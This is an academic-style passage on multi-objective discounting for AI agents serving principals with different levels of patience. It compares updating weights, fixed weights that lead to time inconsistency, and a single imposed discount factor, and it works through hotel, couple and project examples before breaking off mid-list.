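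Millner and Heal note that history independence is weaker than time invariance. A ranking is history independent if, at any given date, it does not depend on what happened earlier. Time invariance also requires the ranking to stay the same from one date to the next. A planner with constant discount factors who follows the updating rule gives up only time invariance. If discount factors depend on states and actions, the planner generally has to give up history independence as well.

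Millner and Heal also describe this behaviour with constant weights, which addresses the concern that reducing the weight of impatient people is unfair. In their description, a person's welfare is the discounted sum of utility over a whole lifetime, counted from the first date and including the past. The past part is fixed and cannot affect any choice. The future part carries a factor of γᵢ^τ because it begins τ steps after the first date. Constant weights on lifetime totals therefore lead to the same choices as changing weights on future utility. On this view, impatient people keep their standing but take more of their benefits early.

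Conversely, a planner who keeps the weights on future utility constant can be described as one who divides each person's lifetime weight by γᵢ at every step. For the play objective, this doubles the weight each day. Because people cannot choose their past, their choices cannot show which description is right.

Under the lifetime description, the sum always discounts from the first date, so a person with γ = 0.5 who looks back after ten steps must count a pleasure at the start 1,024 times as heavily as the same pleasure now. Probably few people see their own lives this way. But a planner might have ethical reasons to judge a whole course of events from its starting point.

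Hayashi (2016), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, defends attention to the past more directly. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent should look only to the future and disregard the past. Hayashi finds this principle unappealing for collective decisions and argues that later judgements must respect the one made at the outset. The obvious objection is that this gives the first date authority over all later ones.

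### A Markov reward on a larger state

Most learning algorithms are designed for a Markov reward. Including the whole history in the state can make the reward Markov, but the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. An agent that chooses between two actions a day has 1,024 possible histories after ten days and more than a million after twenty.

Pitis's augmented state adds only one number per objective. This number, yᵢ, starts at 1, and after each step the agent multiplies it by γᵢ/γ₀, using the discount factors for the state and action just experienced. The objective's current weight is wᵢyᵢ, and the agent's reward is

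w₁y₁R₁ + w₂y₂R₂ + …

This reward depends only on the augmented state and the action, so the Bellman equation applies again.

For work and play, set γ₀ = 0.9. Work's number stays at 1, so its reward is 0.3 every day. Play's number falls by a factor of 0.5/0.9 each day, so the reward for playing is 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.9 would play on the first day and work every day after that, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20.

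The axioms do not determine the combined discount factor γ₀. Setting it to 1 gives weights of 0.5 and 0.9 after the first step, while setting it to 0.9 gives 0.56 and 1. The designer could also choose γ₀ at each step so that the weights always add up to 1. If the weights start at one-half each, γ₀ is 0.70 for the first step and 0.76 for the second, and it approaches 0.9 as the weight on work approaches 1. In all three cases the weights are in the same ratio, so the agent makes the same choices.

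The choice of γ₀ matters when comparing futures that follow different histories, such as when asking whether the agent is better off overall with one future after a day of play or another after a day of work. The agent never has to choose between the two, because it has only one past. Pitis regards the comparison as a normative question and leaves it open, but warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

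Setting γ₀ to the highest individual discount factor is practical because it keeps every yᵢ between 0 and 1, at least when the factors are constant. With γ₀ = 0.5, work's yᵢ would reach 357 after ten steps and keep growing, which would be awkward for a learning algorithm.

### Older results on mixed discount factors

Operations researchers studied such sums long before Pitis. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, trace the first two papers on mixtures of standard criteria to 1982. One of them, by Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, combined average and discounted rewards to manage a statewide system of road pavements. Several discount factors can also arise without any disagreement about patience. For example, the costs of different components may fall at different exponential rates, and a manager who adds them up has a problem of the same form.

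With constant discount factors, the agent can track the number of steps n instead of a separate yᵢ for each objective, because every yᵢ depends only on n. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) adds n to the state, uses the highest discount factor γ₁, and multiplies each objective's reward by (γᵢ/γ₁)ⁿ. This gives an ordinary discounted problem in which every policy has the same value as in the original. There is therefore an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state and n.

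Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) proved in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal plan stops using the clock after a finite time. They also gave an algorithm for finding such a plan, so it can be computed even though the clock has no upper limit.

Carmon explains why the plan eventually stops depending on the date. Any action that is not optimal for the most patient objective reduces that objective by at least some minimum amount. The other objectives can gain only a limited amount from such an action, and their possible gains shrink faster than the patient objective's loss. After some date, the gains are too small to make up for the loss, so every action must be optimal for the most patient objective, and the others can only break ties. The argument requires finitely many states and actions, since otherwise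 some suboptimal actions might reduce the patient objective by arbitrarily small amounts.

The takeover is therefore general. It doesn't depend on the payoffs in the work-and-play example, although the payoffs affect when it happens.

### When the hotel should expand

In the hotel example of Bahmani and colleagues, Alice (γ = 2/3) wants to expand at once and Bob (γ = 1/3) never wants to. If they expand after k years, their discounted values in millions of dollars are

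Alice: 9 + 2 × (2/3)ᵏ

Bob: 4.5 − 2.5 × (1/3)ᵏ

The first number in each line is the value of never expanding. Expansion gives Alice an extra 2 and Bob a loss of 2.5. Delay shrinks both amounts, but Bob's loss shrinks faster, so waiting is better.

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
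| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The updating rule gives the same date. Expanding now instead of next year gains Alice 2/3 and costs Bob 5/3, both measured from the current year. With equal weights, Bob's loss is larger. Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's each year, because her discount factor of 2/3 is twice his of 1/3. After one year her gain counts as 4/3, still less than 5/3. After two years it counts as 8/3, so the agent expands.

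Suppose a planner instead restarts the problem every year with equal weights. In the first year, the planner decides to expand two years later. A year later, the hotel is the same and the weights are equal again, so the planner again decides to wait two years, and it never expands. Judged from the first year, the total is 13.50 instead of 14.11. Bob gets the outcome he wanted, while Alice gets the worst one in the table.

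The right waiting time can be sensitive to the discount factors. An owner with discount factor λ gains from expansion only if λ is above 4/7 (about 0.57). If both owners' factors are above this threshold, they should expand at once, and if both are below it, they should never expand. Waiting can be best only when one factor is above the threshold and the other is below it. If Alice's factor were 0.6 instead of 2/3, the owners should wait four years instead of two.

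### How the algorithm finds the plan

Bahmani and colleagues first find the policy the agent will eventually follow. They solve the problem for the most patient principal alone, then break any ties using the next most patient, and so on. In the hotel example, this gives Alice's policy of expanding at once, which is worth 11 to her and 2 to Bob.

Now suppose the agent departs from this policy for one step and then returns to it. If it waits one year and then expands, Alice gets 3 + (2/3) × 11 = 10.33, a loss of 0.67, and Bob gets 3 + (1/3) × 2 = 3.67, a gain of 1.67. Together they gain 1. Waiting a second year has the same effects discounted by one more year, so Alice loses 0.44 and Bob gains 0.56, a joint gain of 0.11. In the third year, Alice's loss of 0.30 exceeds Bob's gain of 0.19. The agent should therefore wait two years and then expand, for a total of 13 + 1 + 0.11 = 14.11.

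In a larger problem, an early departure can change which states the agent reaches and which departures are available later. The algorithm therefore makes a separate copy of every state for each step, up to the date after which no departure can help. It works backwards from that date, choosing the best action in each copy. It can find the date because once the patient principal's loss outweighs the impatient principal's gain, it does so at every later step. With more than two principals, the algorithm checks the running totals from the most patient downwards, and stops when none is positive for any state or action.

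Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm, as Carmon outlines it, has much the same design. It finds the actions that are optimal for the most patient objective, uses the other objectives to break ties, and fills in the early steps by working backwards. Bahmani and colleagues do not cite it, and their main addition seems to be the analysis of how hard the computation is.

With two principals, the number of steps to unroll is at most about

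log(gain/loss) / log(λ₁/λ₂)

where λ₁ is the higher discount factor, and the gain and loss come from a departure at the first step. For the hotel this is log 2.5/log 2 = 1.3, which rounds up to 2. The number can become very large if the discount factors are almost equal. In one family of examples, the algorithm has to unroll 762 steps when the factors are 10/19 and 11/21 (about 0.526 and 0.524), and 120,324 steps when they are 100/199 and 101/201. The answer is still correct, but it takes longer to find, which is why the guarantee of polynomial running time excludes factors this close together.

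In two of their four worked examples, the agent should follow the most patient principal from the first step, so there is no early period in which it favors the less patient principals. In another, with discount factors of 0.88 and 0.15, one early departure from that policy raises the total from 117.64 to 122.33, about 4%.

### Why forbidding memory makes planning harder

A designer might prefer a policy that does not track time because it is simpler to store and inspect. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can find it in polynomial time for every problem.

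Bahmani and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Their construction uses discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4 and a choice much like the hotel's. The agent can pay 1 now and earn 1 at every later step, or earn 1 now and pay 1 at every later step. Paying first is worth 0.17 to the patient principal and −0.33 to the impatient one. If the choice comes after two steps, discounting turns these values into 0.051 and −0.053, so the agent should earn first. If it comes after three steps, they are 0.027 and −0.021, so the agent should pay first.

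The construction has one such choice for each variable and one for its negation, and the agent can reach these states by a short route or a long one. An agent with a clock can act differently on the two routes, but one without a clock must take the same action in a given state whenever it arrives. Without a clock, it can reach the best possible total only if it chooses its routes so that the same action is best each time it reaches a given state, which is possible exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

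The difficulty comes from coordinating these choices across states. An agent with a clock avoids it because it can treat early and late visits to a state separately, so the larger class of policies is easier to search.

Bahmani and colleagues also timed their algorithm on randomly generated problems, on a desktop computer with about 8 gigabytes of memory. In the first set, two principals had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent had two actions in each state. The running time grew linearly as the number of states rose from 2 to 2,000. The second set had six principals and up to 100,000 states, and the algorithm remained practical. Its running time again grew linearly, excluding the time needed to solve each principal's own problem, which made up most of the total time in large cases.

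They then fixed the number of states at 30 and increased the number of principals from 2 to 101, with discount factors evenly spaced between 0.99 and 0.05. Running time again rose roughly linearly, even though the two most patient principals in the largest group had factors of 0.99 and about 0.98. In the final set of tests, with two principals, running time fell from about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other to about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other.

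These experiments measure planning speed on problems where the agent already knows every reward, transition probability and discount factor. They do not test whether an agent could learn the plan by trial and error, or how much welfare is typically lost by a policy that does not track elapsed time. Still, they make it hard to reject the first position for requiring too much computation when the environment is known.

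## Second position: apply the same weights afresh at every date

Under the updating rule, the hotel expands after two years, when Alice's weight is four times Bob's. At that date Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 2.5, so a planner who still counted them equally would not expand it. Nothing has changed for Bob except that two years have passed, and people who hold the second position think this is no reason to count him for less. They take the weights to express how much each principal matters, so they think the agent should apply the same weights every time it decides.

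This approach also spares the agent from keeping a record of when it started or what it has done. Two agents in the same situation with the same principals will rank their options identically. A principal who joins in year ten needs only a weight, whereas the updating rule would also require a date from which to discount that person's interests. However, the approach is not time-consistent, so the agent may abandon an earlier plan even when it has learned nothing new.

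### How a couple reverses its decision

Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with a couple, Constantine (γ = 0.5) and Patience (γ = 0.8), who share everything and get the same utility from it. They can have 10 units of utility at one date or 15 units one step later, and they choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted values.

| Steps until the earlier reward | Total for 10 at that date | Total for 15 one step later | Choice |
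|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 19.50 | 10 |
| 1 | 13.00 | 13.35 | 15 |
| 2 | 8.90 | 9.56 | 15 |

When the offer is one step away, the couple plans to wait for the 15, but once it is immediate, they take the 10. They change their choice even though Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. With an immediate offer, Constantine would lose 2.5 by waiting and Patience would gain 2, so the couple takes the 10. One step of delay halves Constantine's loss to 1.25 but reduces Patience's gain only to 1.6, so the couple plans to wait.

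### Why the mixture becomes more patient

The same thing happens in any group with mixed discount factors. With fixed weights, the group multiplies a shared utility t steps away by

D(t) = w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …

Its discount factor for the step from t to t + 1 is D(t + 1)/D(t). This is an average of the individual factors, in which person i's share is wᵢγᵢᵗ/D(t). The shares of patient people grow with t, so the average should rise. To prove it, compare two successive steps. The later one has the higher factor exactly when D(t)D(t + 2) is greater than D(t + 1)². For two people, multiplying out gives

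D(t)D(t + 2) − D(t + 1)² = w₁w₂γ₁ᵗγ₂ᵗ(γ₁ − γ₂)²

The right-hand side is positive whenever the weights and discount factors are all positive and the two discount factors differ. A larger group has one such term for each pair of people, and no term is negative.

For Constantine and Patience, the factor is 0.650 for the first step, 0.685 for the second, 0.774 for the sixth and 0.797 for the eleventh, approaching Patience's 0.8. They wait for the 15 when the factor is above 10/15, or 0.667, so they take the 10 only when it is available immediately. Any offer whose ratio of payoffs falls between the factors for two different steps produces a reversal, so every such group has present bias.

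The shares in this average are the weights that the updating rule gives after t steps. An agent with fixed weights uses these shares to plan ahead but returns to the original weights at each new date.

Jackson and Yariv also prove a converse. Suppose a group's members share one utility function, which can take any real value, and the group ranks streams by a weighted sum of that utility across dates. If the group respects unanimous preferences, its date weights must be a weighted sum of the members' exponential weights. The group therefore either uses one of its members' discount factors or has present bias. A planner for Constantine and Patience who used the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would overrule the couple on some choice where they agree, because no mixture of 0.5ᵗ and 0.8ᵗ produces those weights.

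The result also makes evidence of present bias harder to interpret, because an economist who fits one discount function to the averaged choices of people with different discount rates can find present bias even if each person discounts exponentially.

### Hyperbolic discounting from mixed exponentials

With the right mix of people, the group's discounting is exactly hyperbolic. Suppose there is a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The weight on a reward t steps away is the average of γᵗ:

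∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1, although nobody in the population discounts hyperbolically.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has an even simpler source. Suppose a fraction λ of the weight belongs to people who care only about the present (γ = 0), and the rest belongs to people who share an ordinary discount factor γ. Then immediate utility has weight 1, and utility t steps away has weight (1 − λ)γᵗ. The people who care only about the present produce the extra factor of 1 − λ, which penalizes all later utility. Jackson and Yariv describe a close variant in which these people want something now but don't care how much, which gives the group a fixed penalty for delay instead of a proportional one.

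The hyperbolic result depends on how the planner scales each person's utility. Adding raw discounted sums favors patient people. In the evenly spread population, some members have γ so close to 1 that the average value of a steady income, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. A planner could instead multiply each person's value by 1 − γ, so that a steady income of 1 counts as 1 for everybody. The date weights then become 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)), or 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10, …. They fall faster than the hyperbolic weights, but the group still has present bias.

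### Gamma discounting and the Green Book

Martin Weitzman applied the same kind of averaging to public policy in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what discount rate to use for projects against climate change. Their answers averaged about 4% a year, with a standard deviation of about 3%, and roughly fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high rates. If a person with rate r weights a benefit t years away by e⁻ʳᵗ, and the rates have a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average weight is

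(1 + tσ²/μ) to the power −μ²/σ²

and the group's discount rate at a delay of t years is μ/(1 + tσ²/μ). With Weitzman's rounded figures, the rate falls from 4% at first to 2.6% after 25 years and 1.2% after 100. A benefit a century away keeps about 12% of its value, compared with 2% at a constant rate of 4%. The hyperbolic formula is the special case in which the mean and the standard deviation both equal k.

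Weitzman simplified the curve into steps, from 4% for the first five years to zero after three hundred. Governments use similar declining schedules. The Green Book is HM Treasury's manual for appraising UK public spending. Its *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026) sets a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Under this schedule, £100 of benefit in year 125 counts for £2.74 today, about twice what it would at a constant 3.5%.

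The government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), and will review the discount rate every five years. The cut followed a report for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which recommended 3.0% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125.

The British schedule resembles Weitzman's curve but doesn't come from combining citizens' different levels of patience. Only half a percentage point of the 3.5% was for impatience. Another 1% was for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% reflected the expectation that people will be richer later and so gain less from an extra pound. The Treasury lets the rate fall because the future values of these components are uncertain. Freeman and Groom tested that reasoning on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth produced almost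 no decline in the rate. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for a possible lasting change in the growth rate, and even then it fell less steeply than in the existing schedule.

### When re-applying a schedule changes a decision

Suppose a department uses the February schedule to decide whether to spend £100 million in year 40 to gain £103.2 million in year 41. The rate for year 41 is 3.0%, below the project's 3.2% return, so the department approves. If it applies the same schedule afresh each year, it continues to approve the project through year 10. In year 11 the payoff is only 30 years away, so the 3.5% rate applies and the department cancels the project.

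The reversal occurs only if the project's return lies between the two rates, here 3.0% and 3.5%. A project that returned 4% a year would pass at both dates, and one that returned 2% would fail at both. The decision must also still be open, because the department cannot reverse it after spending the money. The reversal disappears if the department takes the first position and measures time from the first date, so that the 3.0% rate starts in the same calendar year whenever the appraisal takes place.

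If the rate declines because of uncertainty, a change of plan need not be inconsistent. A careful planner today would leave the decision for year 40 open, planning to invest if growth turned out to be slow and hold back if it turned out to be fast. Following that plan later is consistent, even if the eventual decision differs from today's forecast. Reviewing the rate every five years in light of new growth forecasts fits this interpretation. Constantine and Patience cannot justify a change of plan this way, because they learn nothing between one step and the next.

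### Naive and sophisticated planners

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz described the problem of a planner who cannot trust their own later decisions. A naive planner, such as the procrastinator, picks the plan that is best by today's weights, takes its first action and then does the same at the next date.

A sophisticated planner predicts what later planners will do and chooses the best action given that prediction. The agent at each date becomes a separate player, usually called a self, in a game. A policy is an equilibrium if no self gains by departing from it when the others follow it.

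Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter applied this approach to general reinforcement learning agents in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). They let the discount weights change with the agent's age and show that the agent is time consistent exactly when its weights on the remaining dates always stay in the same proportions as the original ones. The couple fails this test because their weights on steps 1 and 2 are 1.3 and 0.89 at the start, but 2 and 1.3 for the same steps once they reach step 1. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent that knows it is inconsistent has an equilibrium policy.

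Foresight does not guarantee a good outcome, though. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) notes David Laibson's finding that sophisticated savers with quasi-hyperbolic preferences still save less than exponential ones. The work-and-play and hotel examples show that the outcome can depend heavily on the details. The equilibria worked out below for these examples do not come from Pitis or from Bahmani and colleagues.

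**Work and play without memory.** If the agent cannot remember what it did, today's choice has no effect on what later selves do. Today's self therefore compares only today's rewards, 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work, and plays. Every later self reasons the same way. Playing forever is the only equilibrium, and it is worth 1.00, the same as the naive agent gets.

**Work and play with memory.** Suppose the agent can remember, and every self works if no earlier self has played and plays otherwise. While no self has played, each self chooses to work, because it expects working to lead to work forever, which is worth 3.00, and playing to lead to play forever, which is worth 1.00.

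The threat is also credible in the usual sense. Once somebody has played, a self that expects all the others to play gets 1.00 by joining them and 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 by working alone for a day. But the threat works only if there is no known last day. If there were one, the self on that day would play regardless of what had happened before, so the self before it would have nothing to lose by playing, and so on back to the first day.

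A milder threat is enough. Suppose that after a lapse the agent plays for three more days and then goes back to work.

| What follows from today | Value to today's self |
|---|---|
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then play forever | 1.00 |
| Play today and for three more days, then work | 2.91 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |

But the agent has to impose the penalty on itself, and on the day after a lapse it would prefer a shorter one. On that day, three days of play followed by work are worth 3.06, whereas one day of play followed by work would be worth 3.20. If the agent can shorten the penalty to one day, a lapse leads to only two days of play in total before work resumes. That is worth 3.18, which makes the lapse worthwhile again. An agent that re-plans from scratch every morning seems particularly likely to shorten the penalty.

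Memory also creates too many equilibria. The threat of permanent play can support working from the first day, the first position's plan of one day of play followed by work (3.20), or a pointless five days of play followed by work (2.74). Benthall and Lujan report a similar result from Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who found a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model with quasi-hyperbolic savers. Telling an agent to be sophisticated is therefore not enough, because somebody still has to choose the equilibrium. An agent that remembers past lapses also loses the simplicity that made fixed weights attractive.

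In the hotel example, no threat can make a planner expand now. For a planner with equal weights, waiting is worth at least 13.50 whatever later planners do, while expanding now is worth 13.00. Each planner therefore waits, with or without memory. The sophisticated planner foresees this but cannot prevent it, so the hotel never expands, just as under a naive planner.

### Finding an equilibrium

Suppose Alice's weight is 1.5 and Bob's is still 1. Compared with never expanding, the weighted gain is 0.50 from expanding now and 1.17 from expanding next year. Today's planner will therefore wait if they expect next year's planner to expand, but will expand now if they expect that nobody ever will. A definite rule that depends only on the current state has to be "always expand" or "never expand", and today's planner has a reason to depart from either one. This version of the hotel example therefore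 has no equilibrium in which planners follow such a rule.

In a randomized equilibrium, each year's planner expands with probability 1/7. Waiting and expanding are then both worth 0.50, so no planner can do better by changing that probability. The agent gets less than half of the 1.17 it could have had by committing to expand next year.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, cite an earlier proof that an equilibrium without randomization may not exist even with finitely many states. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a randomized equilibrium exists even with infinitely many states and unlimited rewards. Their policies may depend on the current state and the date but not on earlier actions, which rules out threats based on past lapses. They also note that reinforcement learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting have mostly aimed at the plan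 that is best from the first date, which is the first position's answer.

Proving that an equilibrium exists is easier than finding it. Cao and Wang study policy iteration, which starts with a guess about the value of the future, works out how a self would respond to it, calculates what the future would be worth if every self behaved that way, and repeats. Each round improves the policy in an ordinary decision process, but it may not when preferences are time-inconsistent, because a policy that suits today's self may make things worse once all later selves adopt it too.

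Adding a small bonus for randomness, of size λ, smooths the process by making the agent choose actions by a Boltzmann rule. The method then provably converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium of the smoothed problem if the highest discount factor in the mixture is low enough. The resulting policy is close to an equilibrium of the original problem. A smaller λ brings it closer, but the highest discount factor must then be lower for the proof to apply. In a numerical example with six states, discount factors of 0.85 and 0.10 weighted equally, and λ = 2.5, the change from one round to the next shrank roughly exponentially.

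With weak discounting, the method can fail to converge. The paper's counterexample has two states and gives equal weight to discount factors of 0.99 and 0.01. The agent loses 2 units of reward at every step that it stays in the bad state, and it can give up as many as 4 more for a chance of leaving. Giving up the full 4 makes escape certain, and after that it loses nothing. If the agent expects later selves to leave promptly, it values remaining in the bad state at about −3. That is better than giving up 4 to escape, so it leaves the escape to them. The next round of the calculation assumes that every self does the same, and the value falls to about −51. Escaping is then much better than staying, so every self leaves at once, the value returns to about −3, and the calculation alternates between these two answers forever.

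An equilibrium lies between them, in which the chance of leaving at each step is roughly even, so the failure is due to the algorithm. This matters because the most patient objective often discounts weakly in practice. A discount factor of 0.99 is common in reinforcement learning, and an agent built on fixed weights could be hard to train for reasons unrelated to the problem's size.

### Exploitable reversals

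The standard objection to time inconsistency is that other people can profit from it. Suppose somebody has promised Constantine and Patience 10 units at step 1. At step 0, a dealer offers to replace the promise with 15 units at step 2, for a fee that costs each of them 0.1. The exchange is worth 0.35 to them jointly and the fee costs 0.2, so they accept. At step 1, the dealer offers them 10 immediately in place of the 15, for the same fee. This exchange is worth 0.5 to them jointly, so they accept again. They end up with the 10 they were first promised but have paid two fees, so both are worse off than if they had refused to trade. A dealer with a supply of such offers could repeat this indefinitely.

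Defenders of the second position can reply that only a naive couple can be exploited this way. A sophisticated couple knows at step 0 that it will trade back at step 1, so it can refuse to pay the first fee, which would buy it nothing. Defenders can add that a reversal is not a mistake in itself. When the couple takes the 10 at step 1, it chooses what any newcomer who gave the two partners equal weight would choose.

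This answers the charge of exploitability better than the charge of waste. The sophisticated procrastinator without memory pays no dealer but still ends up with 1.00 a day, although each of its selves would have preferred that they all work. Foresight also gives the agent a reason to restrict its own later choices. In the original hotel example, a planner in the first year would pay up to $0.61 million of the owners' money (14.11 − 13.50) for an unbreakable contract to expand after two years. When the time came, the planner would pay up to $0.50 million to get out of it. An agent given fixed weights to keep it open to reconsideration could therefore sign contracts that prevent it from reconsidering.

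## Third position: impose one discount factor on every objective

Under the third position, the agent applies one discount factor, γ, to every objective, so the weighted rewards add up to an ordinary Markov reward. The agent needs no memory and reverses a plan only after learning something new. Objectives that originally had lower discount rates don't gradually dominate the others, because the agent discounts all future rewards at the same rate.

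In the hotel example, the average of the owners' discount factors is 0.5. Expansion is worthwhile only at factors above 4/7, so an agent that imposes the average never expands. At an imposed factor of 0.6, it would expand at once. No common factor would make it wait two years before expanding, although that plan has the highest total when each owner keeps their own factor.

Imposing a common discount factor changes what the old weights mean, so somebody has to choose them again. In the work and play example, a day of play brings 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, so under any common factor the agent plays forever, which was the worst plan in the original table. Play's original discount factor limited the value of endless play to 1.00, but at γ = 0.9 endless play is worth 5.00. A designer who wants to keep it at 1.00 has to cut the play reward to 0.1 a day, and then the agent works every day.

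### What a common factor overrules

Suppose two principals share the proceeds of a project that brings in 42 now, costs 130 one step later and brings in 100 the step after that. One principal has γ = 0.5 and the other has γ = 0.8. Their agent imposes the average, 0.65.

| | γ | 42 now | −130 after one step | 100 after two steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient principal | 0.5 | 42 | −65 | 25 | +2 |
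| Agent | 0.65 | 42 | −84.5 | 42.25 | −0.25 |
| Patient principal | 0.8 | 42 | −104 | 64 | +2 |

Both principals want the project, and the agent turns it down. As in Jackson and Yariv's proof, the total is a quadratic in γ that dips below zero around the compromise factor:

42 − 130γ + 100γ² = 100(γ − 0.65)² − 0.25

The total is negative only between the roots, 0.6 and 0.7, where the agent's factor lies and neither principal's does. An agent that imposed 0.75 would accept this project, but it would refuse one that brings in 56.15, costs 150 and then brings in 100, which is worth 6.15 to the impatient principal and 0.15 to the patient one. (Accepting only what passes at every rate in the range, a rule that belongs to the fourth position, would also reject both projects.)

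The possible loss grows with the square of the difference between the principals' discount factors. In projects of this shape that end with a payoff of 100, the averaging agent can deny each principal a gain of almost 2.25 when their factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and almost 16 when they are 0.1 and 0.9.

The full Pareto condition also has troubling consequences, at least when people consume separately. Pakhnin recounts a 1982 proof by Truman Bewley that in a standard growth model, every Pareto-optimal allocation eventually drives everyone's consumption towards zero except that of the most patient person. The less patient people borrow to consume early and repay forever after. Even a tiny difference in patience is enough. If two people have logarithmic utility, equal weights and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient one consumes about 2.8 times as much as the other after 100 steps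 and about 160 times as much after 500. Pakhnin concludes that Pareto optimality is a problematic ideal when people differ in patience. Someone who agrees may be willing to relax the Pareto condition.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Defenders of a common factor can also question how much authority the principals' agreement has. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want their traditional way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an outside body should not fund the bridge on the basis of this agreement, because a preference is not in itself a reason. The body has to look at people's reasons for wanting the bridge, and these conflict.

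Mongin had disagreements about probabilities mainly in mind. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, apply the idea to discounting, with a couple deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy the early years but worries about what comes after, and she is very patient. Her partner dreads the early years and looks forward to a grown child, but hardly cares about the future. With equal weights on the two partners, and with childlessness counting as zero, their example gives these figures:

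| | Early years | Grown child | Own γ | Value at own γ | Value at partner's γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2.00 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.76 |
| Partner | −1.90 | 18.00 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 15.92 |

Both decide against the child. Yet their feelings average 0.03 for the early years and 8 for the later period, so the household as a whole should want the child at any positive discount factor. For such cases, Billot and Qu propose the impartial Pareto condition, under which an agreement binds the planner only if it still holds when people evaluate the options with one another's discount factors. The couple's agreement fails this test because each of them would want the child if they had the other's discount factor.

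The +42, −130, +100 project passes this test. The two principals value each receipt and cost identically, so swapping their discount factors leaves both totals at +2. The project is also a less convincing case of spurious agreement than the bridge. The impatient principal accepts because the immediate 42 outweighs later steps with a discounted total of −40. The patient one accepts because the final payoff, discounted to 64, outweighs earlier steps totaling −62. They give different weight to the parts of the project but agree about which parts are good, and neither is mistaken about what will happen.

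At most, Mongin's argument would allow the agent to refuse the project. Mongin says that spurious agreement does not commit the observer to the opposite judgement. The reason for refusing must therefore come from the discount factor the agent imposes, and that factor needs its own defence.

### The case for an average

An average discount factor seems the natural choice because it gives every principal some influence and stays within the range of their views. However, it satisfies the Pareto condition only if that condition is weakened, and Billot and Qu show by how much.

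Under Billot and Qu's impartial condition alone, the planner must average the principals' whole lists of discount weights. With equal shares, factors of 0.5 and 0.8 give weights of 1, 0.65 and 0.445. This planner values the project at +2 and accepts it, but is present-biased, as in the second position. To get a constant factor, Billot and Qu apply the condition only to pairs of streams that are identical after the first two periods, and they require the planner's ranking to be stationary. These requirements hold if and only if the planner discounts exponentially, with a factor that is a weighted average of the individual factors and a one-period utility that is a weighted average of the individual utilities. The two sets of weights may differ, so a planner could trust one person's judgement about time while caring more about another's welfare.

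Their later journal article, *Stationary altruism and time consistency* (2025), states the limit more precisely. If individuals are time consistent, society can also be time consistent without a dictator only when the condition covers comparisons between two periods. Applying the condition to longer comparisons makes society's impatience decline with delay.

The result therefore depends mostly on the restriction to two periods. When people value the payoffs identically, an average never reverses a unanimous judgment about a trade between two dates, and the +42 project falls outside the condition only because it involves three. Billot and Qu defend the restriction by appealing to "perfect altruism", under which each generation weighs itself against the next as it would weigh any later generation against its successor. This seems a good reason for stationarity. It is less clear why an agreement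 that passes the impartial test should bind the planner when it concerns two dates but not three.

The theorem also does not pick out a single average. Billot and Qu prove that the two dates being compared need not be adjacent, and equal shares give different discount factors for different pairs of dates. Comparing now with one step later gives 0.65, with two steps later gives the square root of 0.445 (about 0.667), and with ten steps later gives about 0.747. The planner still refuses the +42 project at 0.667 but accepts it at 0.747.

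### Counting future generations

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) weakens the Pareto condition in a different way, by requiring more people to agree. In its model, a new generation lives in each period and shares a public good. People care about their own period and later ones, but not about the past, and each has a successor with the same tastes and discounting. The planner must follow a preference only if everyone in the present generation and all future ones shares it, a condition Feng and Ke call intergenerational Pareto. They also require the planner to give every individual in every generation a positive weight.

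The +42 project no longer has unanimous support. By the second period the gain of 42 is in the past, and the people then alive face a cost of 130 followed by a gain of 100. They value this at −80 or −50, depending on their patience, so they object. A planner who refuses the project is therefore not overruling a unanimous judgement.

Feng and Ke's main theorem concerns people with different tastes. It assumes:

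- a finite number of periods;
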